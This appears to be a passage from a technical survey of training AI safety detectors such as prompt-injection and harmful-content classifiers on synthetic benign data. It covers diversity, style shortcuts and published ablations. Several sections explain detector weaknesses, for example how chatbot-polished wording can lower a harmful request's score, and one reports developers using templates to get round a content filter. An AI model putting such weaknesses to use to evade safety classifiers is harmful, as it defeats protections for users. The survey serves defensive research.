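With n = 10,000, each of the 100 favored kinds appears about 90 times and only about 950 of the others appear at all, for a total of about 1,050 kinds. A generator that sampled evenly would cover about 6,320 kinds with the same n. The collapsed generator would need about 98,000 samples to cover that many.

Suppose that real users send all 10,000 kinds equally often, and that the detector flags 0.1% of benign requests whose kind appears in its training data and 2% of the rest. The false-positive rate is then 1.8% for a detector trained on the collapsed set and 0.8% for one trained on the even set.

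The developer may not notice how high the real false-positive rate is if they test the classifier on new samples from the collapsed generator. About 91% of those samples belong to kinds already in the training data, so the test gives a false-positive rate of 0.27%, less than a sixth of the real rate.

The assumed 2% is too pessimistic for many kinds of benign input that the training examples don't cover. A detector that has learned from questions about baking will rarely flag questions about gardening. The false flags come from uncovered kinds that resemble an attack, such as a tool output full of legitimate instructions. Coverage also matters less if real users mostly send the same kinds of input that the generator mostly writes.

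### Putting variety into the prompt

The usual remedy for repetition is *seeding*, which means adding varied material to the generation prompt. If each prompt names a kind of text from the developer's list, the list determines which kinds are covered, and the model's own tendencies matter less. Those tendencies still determine whatever the prompt doesn't specify.

Markov and colleagues, on OpenAI's moderation team, used templates with random slots. One template, for writing about self-harm, had slots for the method, the narrator, the narrator's age, the time of the event, the type of text and the writing level. It also required a random word, such as "camera", and banned the phrase "self-harm", which would have given the label away. With ten values in each of six slots, such a template gives a million different prompts. But the text around the slots stays fixed, and Markov and colleagues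 warn that a classifier can overfit to templates, for instance by flagging anything of the form "X is hateful". A classifier could likewise learn to treat a template used only for benign examples as a sign of safety. For one set of hate-speech examples, they avoided this by using the same sentences for both classes, with a demographic group as the subject in the hateful version and an object such as a "black blanket" in the safe one.

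Filling prompt slots at random can leave some combinations without examples. A *grid* avoids this by pairing every topic on a list with every form on another and generating examples for each pair, as in HaloGuard's pipeline. But the grid covers only what its designers thought of, and real messages often mix two topics or fit no listed form. Examples for the same pair also repeat each other, because they are all sampled from nearly the same prompt.

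For their AttrPrompt method, Yu and colleagues asked ChatGPT which attributes matter for a type of text and what values each could take, then selected the best suggestions by hand. For news articles, the attributes were subtopic, location, writing style and length, which gave 600 combinations per news category. Each prompt specified a random combination. This enlarged the vocabulary of the generated articles, but it remained much smaller than that of real ones. The model's biases can also affect the list of attributes and values, since a model that seldom writes about Africa may not suggest African subtopics either.

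A prompt can also describe who is writing. Persona Hub (2024), from the Chinese company Tencent, contains a billion short descriptions of people derived from web data. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) reports that Persona Hub's main public file contains 200,000 personas. A beekeeper and a tax lawyer will ask different harmless questions about chemicals, so personas are an easy source of new topics. However, *DeepPersona* (2025) criticizes synthetic personas as shallow and less diverse than real people. A model can also write the beekeeper's and the lawyer's questions in the same polished sentences.

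Schaeffer and colleagues tested one persona, a poet known for startling images. The persona nearly tripled a measure of how many directions the embeddings spread in, from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas per topic rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant. The idea count is imprecise because many answers were too hard to classify, but a large gain in embedding spread doesn't guarantee a similar gain in the variety of content.

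Developers can instead seed the prompt with a real message and ask for something similar. This brings in topics and phrasing that nobody would have listed. It also brings back the privacy problem, and the outputs can only be as broad as the collection of seeds. The outputs can also be copies of the seeds. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) found many near-duplicates of the human examples in its generated data and had to filter them out.

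Lago and colleagues also compared a plain prompt with three that included human examples, and found no consistent effect on how easily a classifier learned the resulting data. But they used the same few examples in every call, so the result may not hold for a pipeline that picks a new seed for each call.

### Changing the model or the sampling

Several generators should repeat less than one, which is why SingGuard uses 74 models. The gain is smaller than one might expect from that many models, because models from different companies give similar answers. In Jiang and colleagues' data, answers from DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o had an average similarity of 0.81. Some other pairs were near 0.71, which is about the level of answers with different ideas, so overlap is worth measuring before choosing the models. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) tested models on a task that asks for words as unrelated as possible.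 Six models' ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of their output, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most frequent words in all three model families.

*Temperature* is a setting that controls how strongly sampling favors probable words. In the formula for mode collapse, a temperature equal to γ would cancel the exponent and restore the base model's proportions among equally good answers, but it would also weaken the factor that favors good answers over bad ones. Real systems apply temperature word by word, and a few improbable words can make a text incoherent. Raising the temperature has limited benefits in practice. Jiang and colleagues' 61.2% figure came from a temperature of 2.0, with a rule that excludes very improbable words. *The Price of Format*, by Yun, An and colleagues, traces part of the collapse to the markers that chat systems place around each message,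 and reports that the collapse persisted at high temperatures.

A cheaper way to get varied outputs is to ask for several in one call, so that the model can take the earlier ones into account. Zhang and colleagues ask for five answers together with their probabilities. When Tulu 3 wrote poems after preference training, this kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity, compared with 23.8% when they asked for single answers. The probabilities may be unnecessary. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o gave 1,000 answers to simple questions and covered 94.1% of the correct ones when asked plainly for all possible answers, compared with 92.2% when asked for probabilities too. Zhang and colleagues noticed that quality fell when they asked for too many answers at once.

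### Discarding near-duplicates

Developers can also delete repetitive examples after generating them. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes a detector that the software company ServiceNow trained entirely on synthetic data. The developers used several generators and a higher temperature. They discarded a new record if its embedding similarity to an existing one exceeded 0.7, or if a score for shared word sequences exceeded 0.9.

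A similarity threshold of 0.7 may be very strict. With the embedding model that Schaeffer and colleagues used, 54% to 61% of answers with different ideas scored above 0.7 when compared with another answer to the same prompt. AprielGuard's embedding model may behave differently, but the risk of rejecting a distinct record grows with the size of the collection, because one close match among thousands of records is enough to reject it. A filter that compares records across labels can also delete hard negatives. SingGuard's developers avoid this by comparing only within each class.

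Filtering can't add a kind of text that the generator never produced. In the example with 10,000 kinds, it would cut 10,000 samples to about 1,050, and the developer would have to generate more. Lago and colleagues often had to generate 3 to 25 times as much text as they needed, partly because of such filtering. Even then, classifiers trained on the synthetic data did far worse than those trained on human text, with 38% to 43% accuracy on a five-way sentiment task against 58%. Near-duplicates can't explain that difference because they had been filtered out, so removing them is not enough to make generated text a good substitute.

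### Does more variety make a better detector?

On other tasks, variety in training data seems to help. Yu and colleagues found that classifiers of news, reviews and forum posts did better after training on text with random attributes than on text with fixed ones. Random attributes also matched the results of plain prompts at 5% of the querying cost. Zhang and colleagues had models write 1,000 mathematics problems and trained smaller models on them. Without this training, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 32.8%. It fell to 30.6% with problems requested one at a time, which were repetitive, but rose to 34.3% with problems requested in lists and 37.5% with the best version of their own method.

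The closest test on detectors is in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026). It varied the harmful examples and kept the benign ones fixed, so it applies to synthetic benign examples only by analogy. *Activation steering* changes a model's internal state while it writes. The researchers computed a vector v from 128 pairs of texts with and without an undesired trait, such as toxicity, and added λv to the model's hidden state at each step, where λ sets the strength. They then replaced the harmful examples in an existing training set with the steered texts, trained a detector, and tested it on real examples.

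They measured performance by *AUROC*, the probability that a random harmful text scores higher than a random benign one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Trait | Original harmful examples | Written from a prompt | Best steered set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 |
| Unfaithfulness to a source | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 |

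Each steered result is the best of at least 28 runs on the test set, so it overstates how well the method works. Only 41 of 136 configurations did better than the prompted examples.

Stronger steering made the trait more pronounced but usually made the texts less coherent and more alike. Deshpande and colleagues therefore tested which properties of a generated set predicted the detector's AUROC. For sycophancy, a score combining trait strength and coherence had a correlation of 0.38 with AUROC, and adding n-gram diversity raised it to 0.43. For unfaithfulness, adding diversity raised the correlation from −0.05 to 0.27. The correlation rose for both traits, and they recommend including diversity in the score. But the effect is modest, with 28 runs per trait, and coherence alone had a correlation of 0.60 for unfaithfulness. Steering also changes all these properties at once, so the study can't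 isolate the effect of diversity.

It does contain two warnings for anyone who generates benign examples, the first of which is about length. Stronger steering mostly shortened the smaller model's texts and lengthened the larger model's, and a detector could learn to use length as a shortcut. Methods that make benign examples more varied can also change their length. In the experiments of Schaeffer and colleagues, rewording the prompt changed the median length to between 0.74 and 3.01 times the original.

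Deshpande and colleagues replaced the original harmful examples with synthetic ones instead of mixing the two, because with the original data still present, even poor synthetic examples produced detectors about as good as the original. If benign examples behave the same way, variety matters most to a developer with no real benign text, and an experiment that adds synthetic negatives to a large real pool may show little effect. AUROC also averages over all thresholds, so none of these results measure performance at the very low false-positive rates that deployed detectors need.

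### Variety and correct labels

Models lose some variety because they make fewer mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues measured this effect on tasks with checkable answers. On a set of programming problems, only 38% of the diversity loss remained when they counted only correct answers, so most of the loss came from fewer errors. On an instruction-following test, 83% remained. Trying to restore a generator's variety can bring back some of the errors, and the worst error in a negative class is a harmful text labeled benign.

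Unusual prompts raise this risk because the generator's output matches them less reliably. Wrong labels are also harder to find in varied data. A reviewer can in effect check 90 near-copies of one request by reading one of them, but has to judge nearly every example in a varied set separately. Markov and colleagues found that quantity doesn't make up for bad labels. Their classifier got worse when they added twice as much synthetic text as they had labeled data, with labels taken from the prompts.

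Yu and colleagues offer a partial solution. They distinguish attributes that mean the same in every class, such as length, from attributes whose values depend on the class, such as subtopic. A subtopic can fit more than one class, which makes the label ambiguous. For example, "Effect of trade tariffs on manufacturing companies" was a candidate for the economy category, but it fits international business equally well. They asked ChatGPT to compare each such value with the five most similar categories and dropped it if it fitted any of them.

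The same split works for a detector. Spelling mistakes, message length and politeness rarely make a harmless question harmful, so developers can vary them freely as long as they vary them equally in the harmful class. Changing the purpose or level of technical detail can change the label, so developers need to check every example where they vary these.

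## Tests of whether detectors learn the generator's writing style

Generated examples can cover every topic on a developer's list and still read as if one person had written them all. If this is true only of the benign examples, a detector can separate the classes by style, and its test scores can overstate how much it has learned about harm. There is solid evidence that language models have a recognizable writing style and that classifiers pick up traces of generated training text. The evidence that safety detectors flag real users for not writing like a model is weaker.

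### How recognizable a model's writing is

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and collected 11,000 answers from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model to predict which model had written an answer, and tested it on the rest. It was correct 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Because the prompts were the same, the classifier couldn't rely on differences in topic.

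To find out which features carry the fingerprint, they altered the answers and trained new classifiers on the altered text.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full answers | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only (bold, headings, lists), with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
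| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| A one-paragraph summary by another model | 58.1% |

A simple classifier that weighted only single words and two-word phrases identified which model wrote an answer with 85.5% accuracy. GPT-4o favored "certainly" and "overall", while Claude favored "according to" and "based on".

These figures are for answers, but an input detector trains on requests. They probably overstate how recognizable generated requests are, because answers are usually longer and a request would not open with a word such as "Certainly!" The study also compares models only with each other, not with people. The models' style was still recognizable across different prompts in a test with four smaller open models, where a classifier trained on answers to mostly synthetic prompts reached 92.4% on answers to real users' prompts from WildChat.

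### Traces of generated text in finished classifiers

A fingerprint matters here only if classifiers respond to it. In *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether an outsider can tell from a classifier's behavior that its training data included generated text. They trained classifiers to identify the sentiment of film reviews, the topic of news articles, and spam in email. They trained some only on real text and others on text from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Mistral or ChatGLM3, either alone or mixed with real text.

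In the simplest audit, the auditor gives a classifier 200 generated texts and averages its *confidence*, the probability it assigns to the correct label. If the average exceeds a threshold, the auditor concludes that the classifier was trained on generated text. Wu and colleagues set the threshold using 20 reference classifiers whose training data they knew. The audit was right 86.8% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. An audit that requires access to the classifier's parameters reached 94.4%.

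Training on generated text thus makes classifiers unusually confident about generated text. This could mislead a developer who sets a detector's threshold using generated benign examples. If those examples score unusually low, a threshold that flags 0.1% of them may flag a much larger share of real benign text. For the harmful class, Deshpande and colleagues advise developers to test on an independent collection of real harmful text before deployment, not only on held-out synthetic text.

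The audit doesn't prove that the classifiers used style as a shortcut. When all the training text was synthetic, the generator wrote the examples for every class, so the presence of machine style couldn't predict the label. Wu and colleagues suggest another reason for the confidence. A generator is given the label before it writes, so it may produce clearer examples of each class than people do. The classifiers trained on generated text were also about as accurate on real test data as the others, although the researchers had chosen their generation prompts to achieve this.

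### When a fingerprint becomes a shortcut

Style becomes a shortcut when machine-written text is more common in one class than in the other during training, and this difference doesn't hold in use. Let b be the share of benign training examples with machine style, and h the share of harmful ones. A detector that fits its training data well will multiply the odds of harm for a human-written text by

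(1 − h) / (1 − b).

If a model wrote 90% of the benign examples (b) and 10% of the harmful ones (h), then people wrote 10% of the benign examples and 90% of the harmful ones. Human style alone therefore multiplies the odds that an example is labeled harmful by 9.

Suppose the content of a human-written request favors "benign" 4 to 1 and the two classes are equally common. Based on content alone, the odds of harm are 1/4, a probability of 0.20. Including style raises the odds to 9/4, a probability of 0.69. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags a request it should let through.

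The same cue lowers recall. If a harmful request's content favors "harmful" 4 to 1, the classifier should assign it a 0.80 probability of harm. If the sender first has a chatbot polish the wording, the cue reduces the odds from 4 to 4/9 and the probability to 0.31.

This calculation assumes that style and content are independent within each class and that the detector uses both cues fully. If content separates the training classes almost perfectly, the detector may give style less weight. The same arithmetic applies to trigger words and to any other feature that indicates which dataset a text came from.

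### Three ways to compose the training set

The size of the style cue depends on which classes the generator writes.

| Training set | Benign examples with machine style | Harmful examples with machine style | Effect of human style on the odds of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the benign class is synthetic | 90% | 10% | Multiplied by 9 |
| One generator writes both classes | 100% | 100% | Undetermined |
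| Both classes are half real, half synthetic | 50% | 50% | None |

If one generator writes both classes, the detector can't use machine style to tell them apart, because every example has it. But the detector is then never trained on human-written text, so the training data doesn't determine how it treats that text. Both classes also differ from real traffic, and the detector could either flag benign text or miss harmful text.

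Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how much performance can be lost when generators write both classes of the training data. The study trained activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal state, on such conversations and tested them on separate evaluation sets. In one task, probes had to recognize whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Probes trained on the evaluation data itself, with separate portions held out for testing, reached an AUROC of 0.98. Probes trained on 590 synthetic conversations averaged 0.71 when the generation prompt contained only a definition and one contrasting pair.

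Style is probably not the main cause of that gap. The choice among four generators explained almost none of the variation in the level probes reached. This would be expected if a generator's style cancels out between the classes, but it could also mean that all four share the same unhelpful style. Checkervarty found that coverage mattered more. When the training set lacked the kind of instruction failure under test, examples of other kinds gave only about two thirds of the improvement.

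Using one generator for both classes doesn't guarantee that they share a style. *SingGuard-NSFA* describes a generation prompt that asks for matched risky and benign examples that share surface features but that a classifier can still tell apart. A generator can meet both requirements by habitually wording the two classes differently, as with the "Write" and "How to" openings in SingGuard's published examples.

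Mixing real and synthetic text in both classes is the safest of the three designs, and audits by Wu and colleagues offer some support for it. Using real texts as queries, Wu and colleagues correctly identified 93.2% of classifiers in the test with fully synthetic training sets, but only 67.5% in the test with mixtures. On real text, classifiers trained on mixtures behaved much more like those trained only on real text than classifiers trained on fully synthetic sets did.

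Real harmful text is scarce, so a developer might manage to make half of the benign class real but only a tenth of the harmful class. Human style would then divide the odds of harm by 5, and the detector's estimated probability of harm for the human-written version of the harmful request above would drop from 0.80 to 0.44. In this case, adding real benign text reduces false alarms partly by making the detector underestimate harm in human-written text. Developers therefore need similar proportions of real text in both classes, or another way to equalize style, such as using pairs of web pages that differ only in whether they contain the attack.

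### Indirect evidence from safety systems

No published experiment that isolates this shortcut in a safety detector has turned up, although work on fake-news or hate-speech detectors may contain one. Such an experiment would have a model rewrite real benign requests without changing their content. It would then train one detector on the originals and another on the rewrites, using the same harmful examples for both, and compare their false-positive rates on new requests from real users. A third detector, trained on rewritten text in both classes, would show whether balancing the style removes any difference.

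The closest test is in *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026), which describes two detectors built for financial applications at JPMorgan Chase, one for prompt injections and one for off-topic questions. The imbalance is reversed here, because a model wrote all the unsafe training examples and all the safe ones were real user queries. If the detectors learned the model's writing style, they should miss unsafe queries written by people.

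To make the unsafe examples more realistic, the researchers showed a judge model one real and one generated query and asked which was which, and why. Another model used the judge's reasons to revise the generation prompt, and the cycle repeated. The researchers trained some detectors on the resulting data and others on data from a single pass, then tested them only on real, human-labeled queries. With the repeated revisions, macro F1 (the average of the two classes' F1 scores) rose from 0.86 to 0.92 for prompt injection and from 0.45 to 0.66 for off-topic questions.

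The off-topic test had 154 safe and 46 unsafe queries. The F1 and accuracy scores imply that the first detector caught only about 2 of the unsafe queries and the second about 22. False alarms rose from about 11 to about 24. A detector that had learned to treat human writing style as safe would behave much like the first one. But the revised prompts changed both the content and the style of the examples, so the improvement may have come from better attacks and off-topic questions.

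Style seems to have a similar effect on chat models. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) proposes that a model fine-tuned on benign instructions in one style, such as requests for lists or poems, learns to associate that style with benign intent. Fine-tuning on a single style made Llama 3.1 8B less safe on jailbreak queries, and mixing in training data without the style reduced the effect. Adding 50 safety examples in the matching style also helped preserve safety. That remedy resembles balancing style across a detector's two classes, but the evidence is by analogy because a chat model that refuses requests is not a detector.

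HaloGuard's early false alarms on harmless Chinese text are a clearer example of a safety detector using a surface feature as a cue for harm, though the feature was script, not style. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that even after the developers began translating both harmful and benign examples, the smaller model flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 22.1% in English.

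Class imbalance can't explain those remaining errors. Harmful prompts make up 28.7% of the training data in the Indic group and 30.1% in the Southeast Asian group, compared with 45.4% in English, which should make the detector more lenient in the two non-English groups. The detector's weak command of those languages is a more likely cause. A high false-positive rate on unfamiliar text therefore isn't enough to show that a detector has learned a shortcut, whether the text is in another language or is ordinary human prose.

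### Making generated text read like real text

Asking the generator for a different format changes its style only a little. When Sun and colleagues asked four open models for plain text without lists or bold type, a classifier still identified the right model 91.4% of the time, compared with 96.3% without that instruction. With a limit of one paragraph and 100 words, its accuracy was 93.0%. Changing the sampling settings seems unlikely to alter the style much either, since a classifier could barely distinguish one model's answers at five temperatures between 0 and 1.

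Conditioning the generator on real prompts gives it a style to imitate. *HaloGuard 1.0* calls its version *style anchoring*. The pipeline retrieves an existing prompt on a related topic, and the generator writes new text with a similar length, tone and vocabulary. It writes the harmful prompt and its benign counterpart in a single call, so both should share the retrieved prompt's style. If this works, it addresses both the difference in style between the classes and their difference from real traffic.

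The result depends on the anchors. HaloGuard's pools hold about 161,000 prompts, including 49,550 from the WildGuard safety dataset and 5,603 from WildChat. Many of the prompts come from benchmarks and collections of attacks, so their style may not match how a particular product's users write.

The pipeline also has a model rewrite some of the prompts in a more human voice. This may not remove the generator's style, since Sun and colleagues' classifier still identified the source model for 91.4% of answers after another model had paraphrased them. Their paraphrasing prompt didn't ask for a human voice, however, so HaloGuard's rewriting may remove more of the original style. It may also replace one model's style with another's.

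HaloGuard's third measure is to control prompt length. The developers sort prompts into length bands and found that models tend to write about one band longer than requested. They adjust how often they request each band to compensate, and they keep some very short, fragmentary prompts. Without such a correction, a detector trained on long synthetic benign prompts and short real attacks could treat brevity as a sign of harm. The right target lengths vary by product, since OpenAI's production prompts were much longer than public text.

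All three measures are sensible, but as with HaloGuard's pairs, the developers report no comparison with a detector trained without them.

*Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) tested style-matched data, but for harmful examples. Baszta is a Polish detector with five categories of harm. The benchmark its developers cared about, Gadzi Język, contains commands to a model, such as "Write how...", while most of their training data were statements. They therefore created harmful commands in the benchmark's style, with 340 about crime, 272 about sex and 200 about self-harm. A content filter blocked about 90% of the requests for self-harm examples, so they built those from templates.

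Baszta's developers report that the F1 score for crime rose from 0.675 to 0.985 after they added style-matched crime prompts. This is weak evidence that the prompts helped, because crime is a correct label for 505 of the benchmark's 520 prompts, and a detector that labeled every prompt as crime would also score 0.985. An earlier version of Baszta, with augmented data but no style-matched crime prompts, got the same score. A later experiment gives better evidence, since removing all synthetic data from one configuration lowered its average F1 over the five categories from 0.633 to 0.472. But the developers chose the thresholds on the benchmark itself, which contains no safe text, so the result does not measure false positives.

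False positives are the main risk of this approach, because all the generated commands are harmful and the detector may learn to flag commands in general. With the thresholds that gave it the best benchmark scores, the final model flagged every safe text as crime. After the developers refitted the thresholds on data that included safe examples, it flagged 5.5% of the safe text in its own validation data and 35.7% of the harmless prompts in the Polish part of PolyGuardPrompts, a set of prompts to language models. A detector that had learned to flag commands would be expected to show this gap, but machine translation and differences in labeling could also contribute. A next test could add harmless commands in the same style.

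### Two checks for developers

A developer can check for a style cue by training a classifier to tell real texts from generated ones with the same label, such as real and generated benign examples. An accuracy near 50% on equal numbers of each means the classifier found no usable difference. If accuracy is high, the developer can help separate style from subject matter by matching the topics and lengths of the two sets, removing formatting or shuffling the words, and measuring how far accuracy falls.

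The check would be unreliable if the real and generated examples had different labels, as an experiment by Lakara and colleagues illustrates. All their real examples were safe and all their generated ones were unsafe. When they let an optimizer rewrite the judge's instructions, the task drifted from spotting generated language to spotting harmful content, so they had to keep the original instructions.

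High accuracy shows only that the fingerprint exists. To find out whether a detector could use it as a shortcut, the developer should also run the check on the harmful class and compare how common machine style is in each class. If it appears in 80% of benign examples and 60% of harmful ones, human style doubles the odds that an example is harmful. The developer can then rebalance the data or try domain-adversarial training, which discourages a detector from using features that reveal the source.

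A second check tests whether the detector uses the cue. The developer has the generator paraphrase real benign texts and compares the detector's scores before and after. In the example with b at 90% and h at 10%, paraphrasing would change the factor of 9 to 1/9, so the odds of harm would fall 81-fold and the probability would drop from 0.69 to 0.03. Scores are more informative than flags because, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a thousand benign texts produce only about one flag.

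Paraphrasing can lower a text's harm score even if the detector hasn't learned the generator's style, because the model may also remove insults, spelling mistakes or alarming words. The developer can ask for paraphrases that keep the sensitive terms, and can run the same test on real harmful texts. If the harmful texts' scores also fall, and a reviewer confirms that the paraphrased requests are still harmful, the detector has probably learned to associate machine style with benign text.

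A detector whose scores don't change under paraphrase may still rely on the kinds of request that a model tends to invent, because a paraphrase keeps the subject and much of the structure of the original. Testing for that requires benign text whose subject and structure the generator did not influence.

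## Experiments that add or remove generated benign examples

Training a detector with and without generated benign examples, while keeping everything else the same, is the most direct way to measure their effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and the developers of several injection detectors have run such experiments, and most found that the generated examples help. It is harder to tell how much of the gain would remain on real traffic, because the experiments often used similar generated text to train the detector, set its threshold and test it.

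### Anthropic's harmless list

Sharma and colleagues trained two versions of their chemical-weapons classifiers with the same fixed pool of benign text. For one version, they added benign examples that a model wrote from the list of permitted topics. This improved robustness, meaning the classifiers' success at stopping jailbreaks, by over 40%.

Benign training examples help a detector catch attacks through their effect on the threshold t. Developers set t to meet a target false-positive rate, so the highest-scoring benign queries determine it. If training lowers those scores, developers can lower t without raising the false-positive rate, and the detector catches harmful queries that used to score just below the old threshold.

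Suppose that 2% of benign queries are about chemistry, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that all other benign queries score below 0.5. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector can flag one benign chemistry query in twenty, so the threshold t must be 0.95. If the scores of harmful queries are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, recall is 10%. Now suppose that training on harmless chemistry compresses the benign chemistry scores into the range from 0 to 0.6 and leaves the scores of harmful queries unchanged. The threshold drops to 0.57 and recall rises to 86%.

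The size of this gain depends on the text used to set the threshold. If the calibration sample in the example had contained no chemistry, both detectors could have used a threshold of 0.5 and caught every harmful query. The difference between them would have appeared only in use, when the first flagged half of benign chemistry questions and the second flagged 17%.

In describing this experiment, Sharma and colleagues say only that the calibration text consisted of harmless queries. They think the generated examples produced the gain by helping the classifiers recognize those queries as harmless. If a model wrote the queries from the same list of topics, the version without the generated examples was at a disadvantage, because its threshold depended on a kind of text it had never seen in training. Calibrating on real users' messages would be a fairer test and might show a smaller gain.

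Writing style could have added to that disadvantage. Without the harmless list, the harmful queries in the training data came from a model and the benign ones came from contractors, so the classifier may have learned to associate machine style with harm. It would then have scored generated harmless queries too high because of their style alone, which would have pushed the threshold up further.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues divided the permitted topics into three groups and retrained the classifiers without each group in turn. The groups were harmless chemistry, harmless topics outside chemistry, and harmful topics outside chemistry, such as planning an assassination. Removing any of the groups clearly reduced performance, especially for the classifier that checks the main model's answers. No single group mattered most for both classifiers.

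The result for harmless topics outside chemistry is the most surprising, because the contractors' pool presumably already contained many everyday requests. Entries that reuse weapons vocabulary, such as "Purification of natural gas", may explain it. The generated everyday requests may also have helped by giving the benign class more machine-written text. The experiment removed the whole group at once, so it can't separate these explanations.

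Removing a group also made the training set smaller. Sharma and colleagues don't describe replacing the removed examples with an equal number of texts written by contractors. Their experiments therefore support adding generated examples to a fixed set of real ones, but they don't show that generated examples are better than more real ones.

### OpenAI's contrastive examples

In an older experiment, Markov and colleagues at OpenAI tested their classifiers on real traffic. They trained first on about 90,000 labeled public texts, then added 69,000 curated synthetic examples, and then 60,000 labeled production samples. Average precision on hateful content (1 is perfect) rose from 0.417 to 0.551 with the synthetic examples and to 0.843 with the production samples.

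The synthetic set contained both classes, so the improvement can't be attributed to the benign examples alone. Markov and colleagues attribute it to the contrast in their hate-speech templates, which insert either a demographic group or an object such as a blanket into the same sentence. Neither the insult nor the name of the group is enough to predict the label, so the classifier has to learn the combination.

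The gain varied by category. Average precision rose from 0.592 to 0.779 on sexual content involving minors but fell from 0.165 to 0.093 on extremely graphic violence. Markov and colleagues also tried domain-adversarial training on each version, using another 100,000 unlabeled production texts.

| Training data | Hate, ordinary training | Hate, adversarial training | Mean of eight categories, ordinary | Mean of eight categories, adversarial |
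|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | 0.417 | 0.491 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| With synthetic examples | 0.551 | 0.476 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| With production samples too | 0.843 | 0.818 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

With adversarial training, the synthetic examples made almost no difference on average. Some of their benefit may therefore have come from making the classifier less dependent on quirks of the public datasets, which unlabeled real text could also do. For hate, however, synthetic examples with ordinary training gave the best score that Markov and colleagues achieved without production labels.

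By contrast, adding the larger set of generated text, which was twice the size of the labeled data and took its labels from the prompts, made the classifier worse. One likely reason is that these labels were less reliable. Replacing a group with a blanket in a template makes the label certain, but a model asked for a safe text may write an unsafe one. If 10% of the larger set were mislabeled, those examples would make up 6.7% of the combined training data.

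The two experiments also had different starting points. The curated examples were added to public text that matched production traffic poorly, so there was much room for improvement. The noisy examples were added to a large dataset with carefully checked labels. Markov and colleagues point out that many of the studies in which generated data helped started with only a handful of labeled examples. Because label quality and starting data both differed between the two experiments, we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference in results.

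### Sentences built around trigger words

Injection detectors often treat particular words as signs of an attack. For example, the second version of ProtectAI's detector flagged the harmless question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" and gave most of its attention to "ignore". *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) describes a way to find such *trigger words* and correct the detector with generated sentences. The paper's own detector, also called InjecGuard, was later renamed PIGuard.

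The researchers first trained DeBERTa, a small open language model, to detect injections, using benign texts and attacks from 20 public datasets. They then tested the detector on every entry in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can't be an injection, so any word it flagged was one it had wrongly learned to treat as an attack.

Next, Li and Liu had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write benign sentences around one, two or three of these words, chosen at random. They used a language model to check that the sentences were harmless, then added them to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch. They describe generating 1,000 sentences but list 762 in the final training set, presumably because the check removed the rest. Those 762 make up only 1.2% of the benign examples.

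To test the result, they built *NotInject*, a set of 339 benign sentences containing words that are common in attacks. They found these words by ranking all words by frequency in a benign collection and in an attack collection, and computing

Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w),

where R_b is a word's rank in the benign collection and R_m its rank in the attacks. A word that ranks 5,000th in benign text and 50th in attacks scores 4,950. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words from the top of the list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 sentences with one trigger word each, 113 with two and 113 with three, and people checked that all of them were harmless. Any flag on NotInject is therefore a false positive.

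Li and Liu report results for several versions of the detector. The column for other benign text covers benign examples from two outside benchmarks, PINT and WildGuard.

| Training data | NotInject flagged | Other benign text flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 24.8% | 21.5% | 70.2% |
| With generated attacks | 35.7% | 18.6% | 76.0% |
| With generated benign sentences | 10.6% | 15.3% | 71.6% |
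| With both | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

The generated attacks were 435 injections in formats that the public datasets rarely covered, such as JSON and log files. They raised recall but also made the detector more likely to flag text because it contained trigger words. Similarly, Anthropic's classifiers refused too much when it trained them on every attack that its automated red teaming counted as successful.

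Adding the benign sentences to the version with generated attacks cut the false alarms on NotInject from 121 to 43, and recall rose slightly. When Li and Liu continued training the detector instead of retraining it from scratch, it still flagged 31.9% of NotInject. A shortcut may be harder to remove once the detector has learned it. They also tried an existing method for suppressing shortcuts during training, which lowered the false-positive rate on NotInject to 13.3%, but recall fell to 65.5%.

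The number of generated sentences matters too.

| Sentences generated | NotInject flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.7% | 76.0% |
| 500 | 25.4% | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| 2,000 | 7.4% | 71.1% |

The first 500 sentences reduced false alarms and raised recall, so the detector got better at telling attacks from harmless text. Adding more sentences lowered both false alarms and recall, which could mean only that the detector was flagging less text overall. Comparing recall at a fixed false-positive rate would show whether the detector was still improving, but Li and Liu report only accuracy. They also chose 1,000 sentences because that number gave the best average on the test sets, so the final result looks somewhat better than it would on new data.

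### Hard negatives in an email detector

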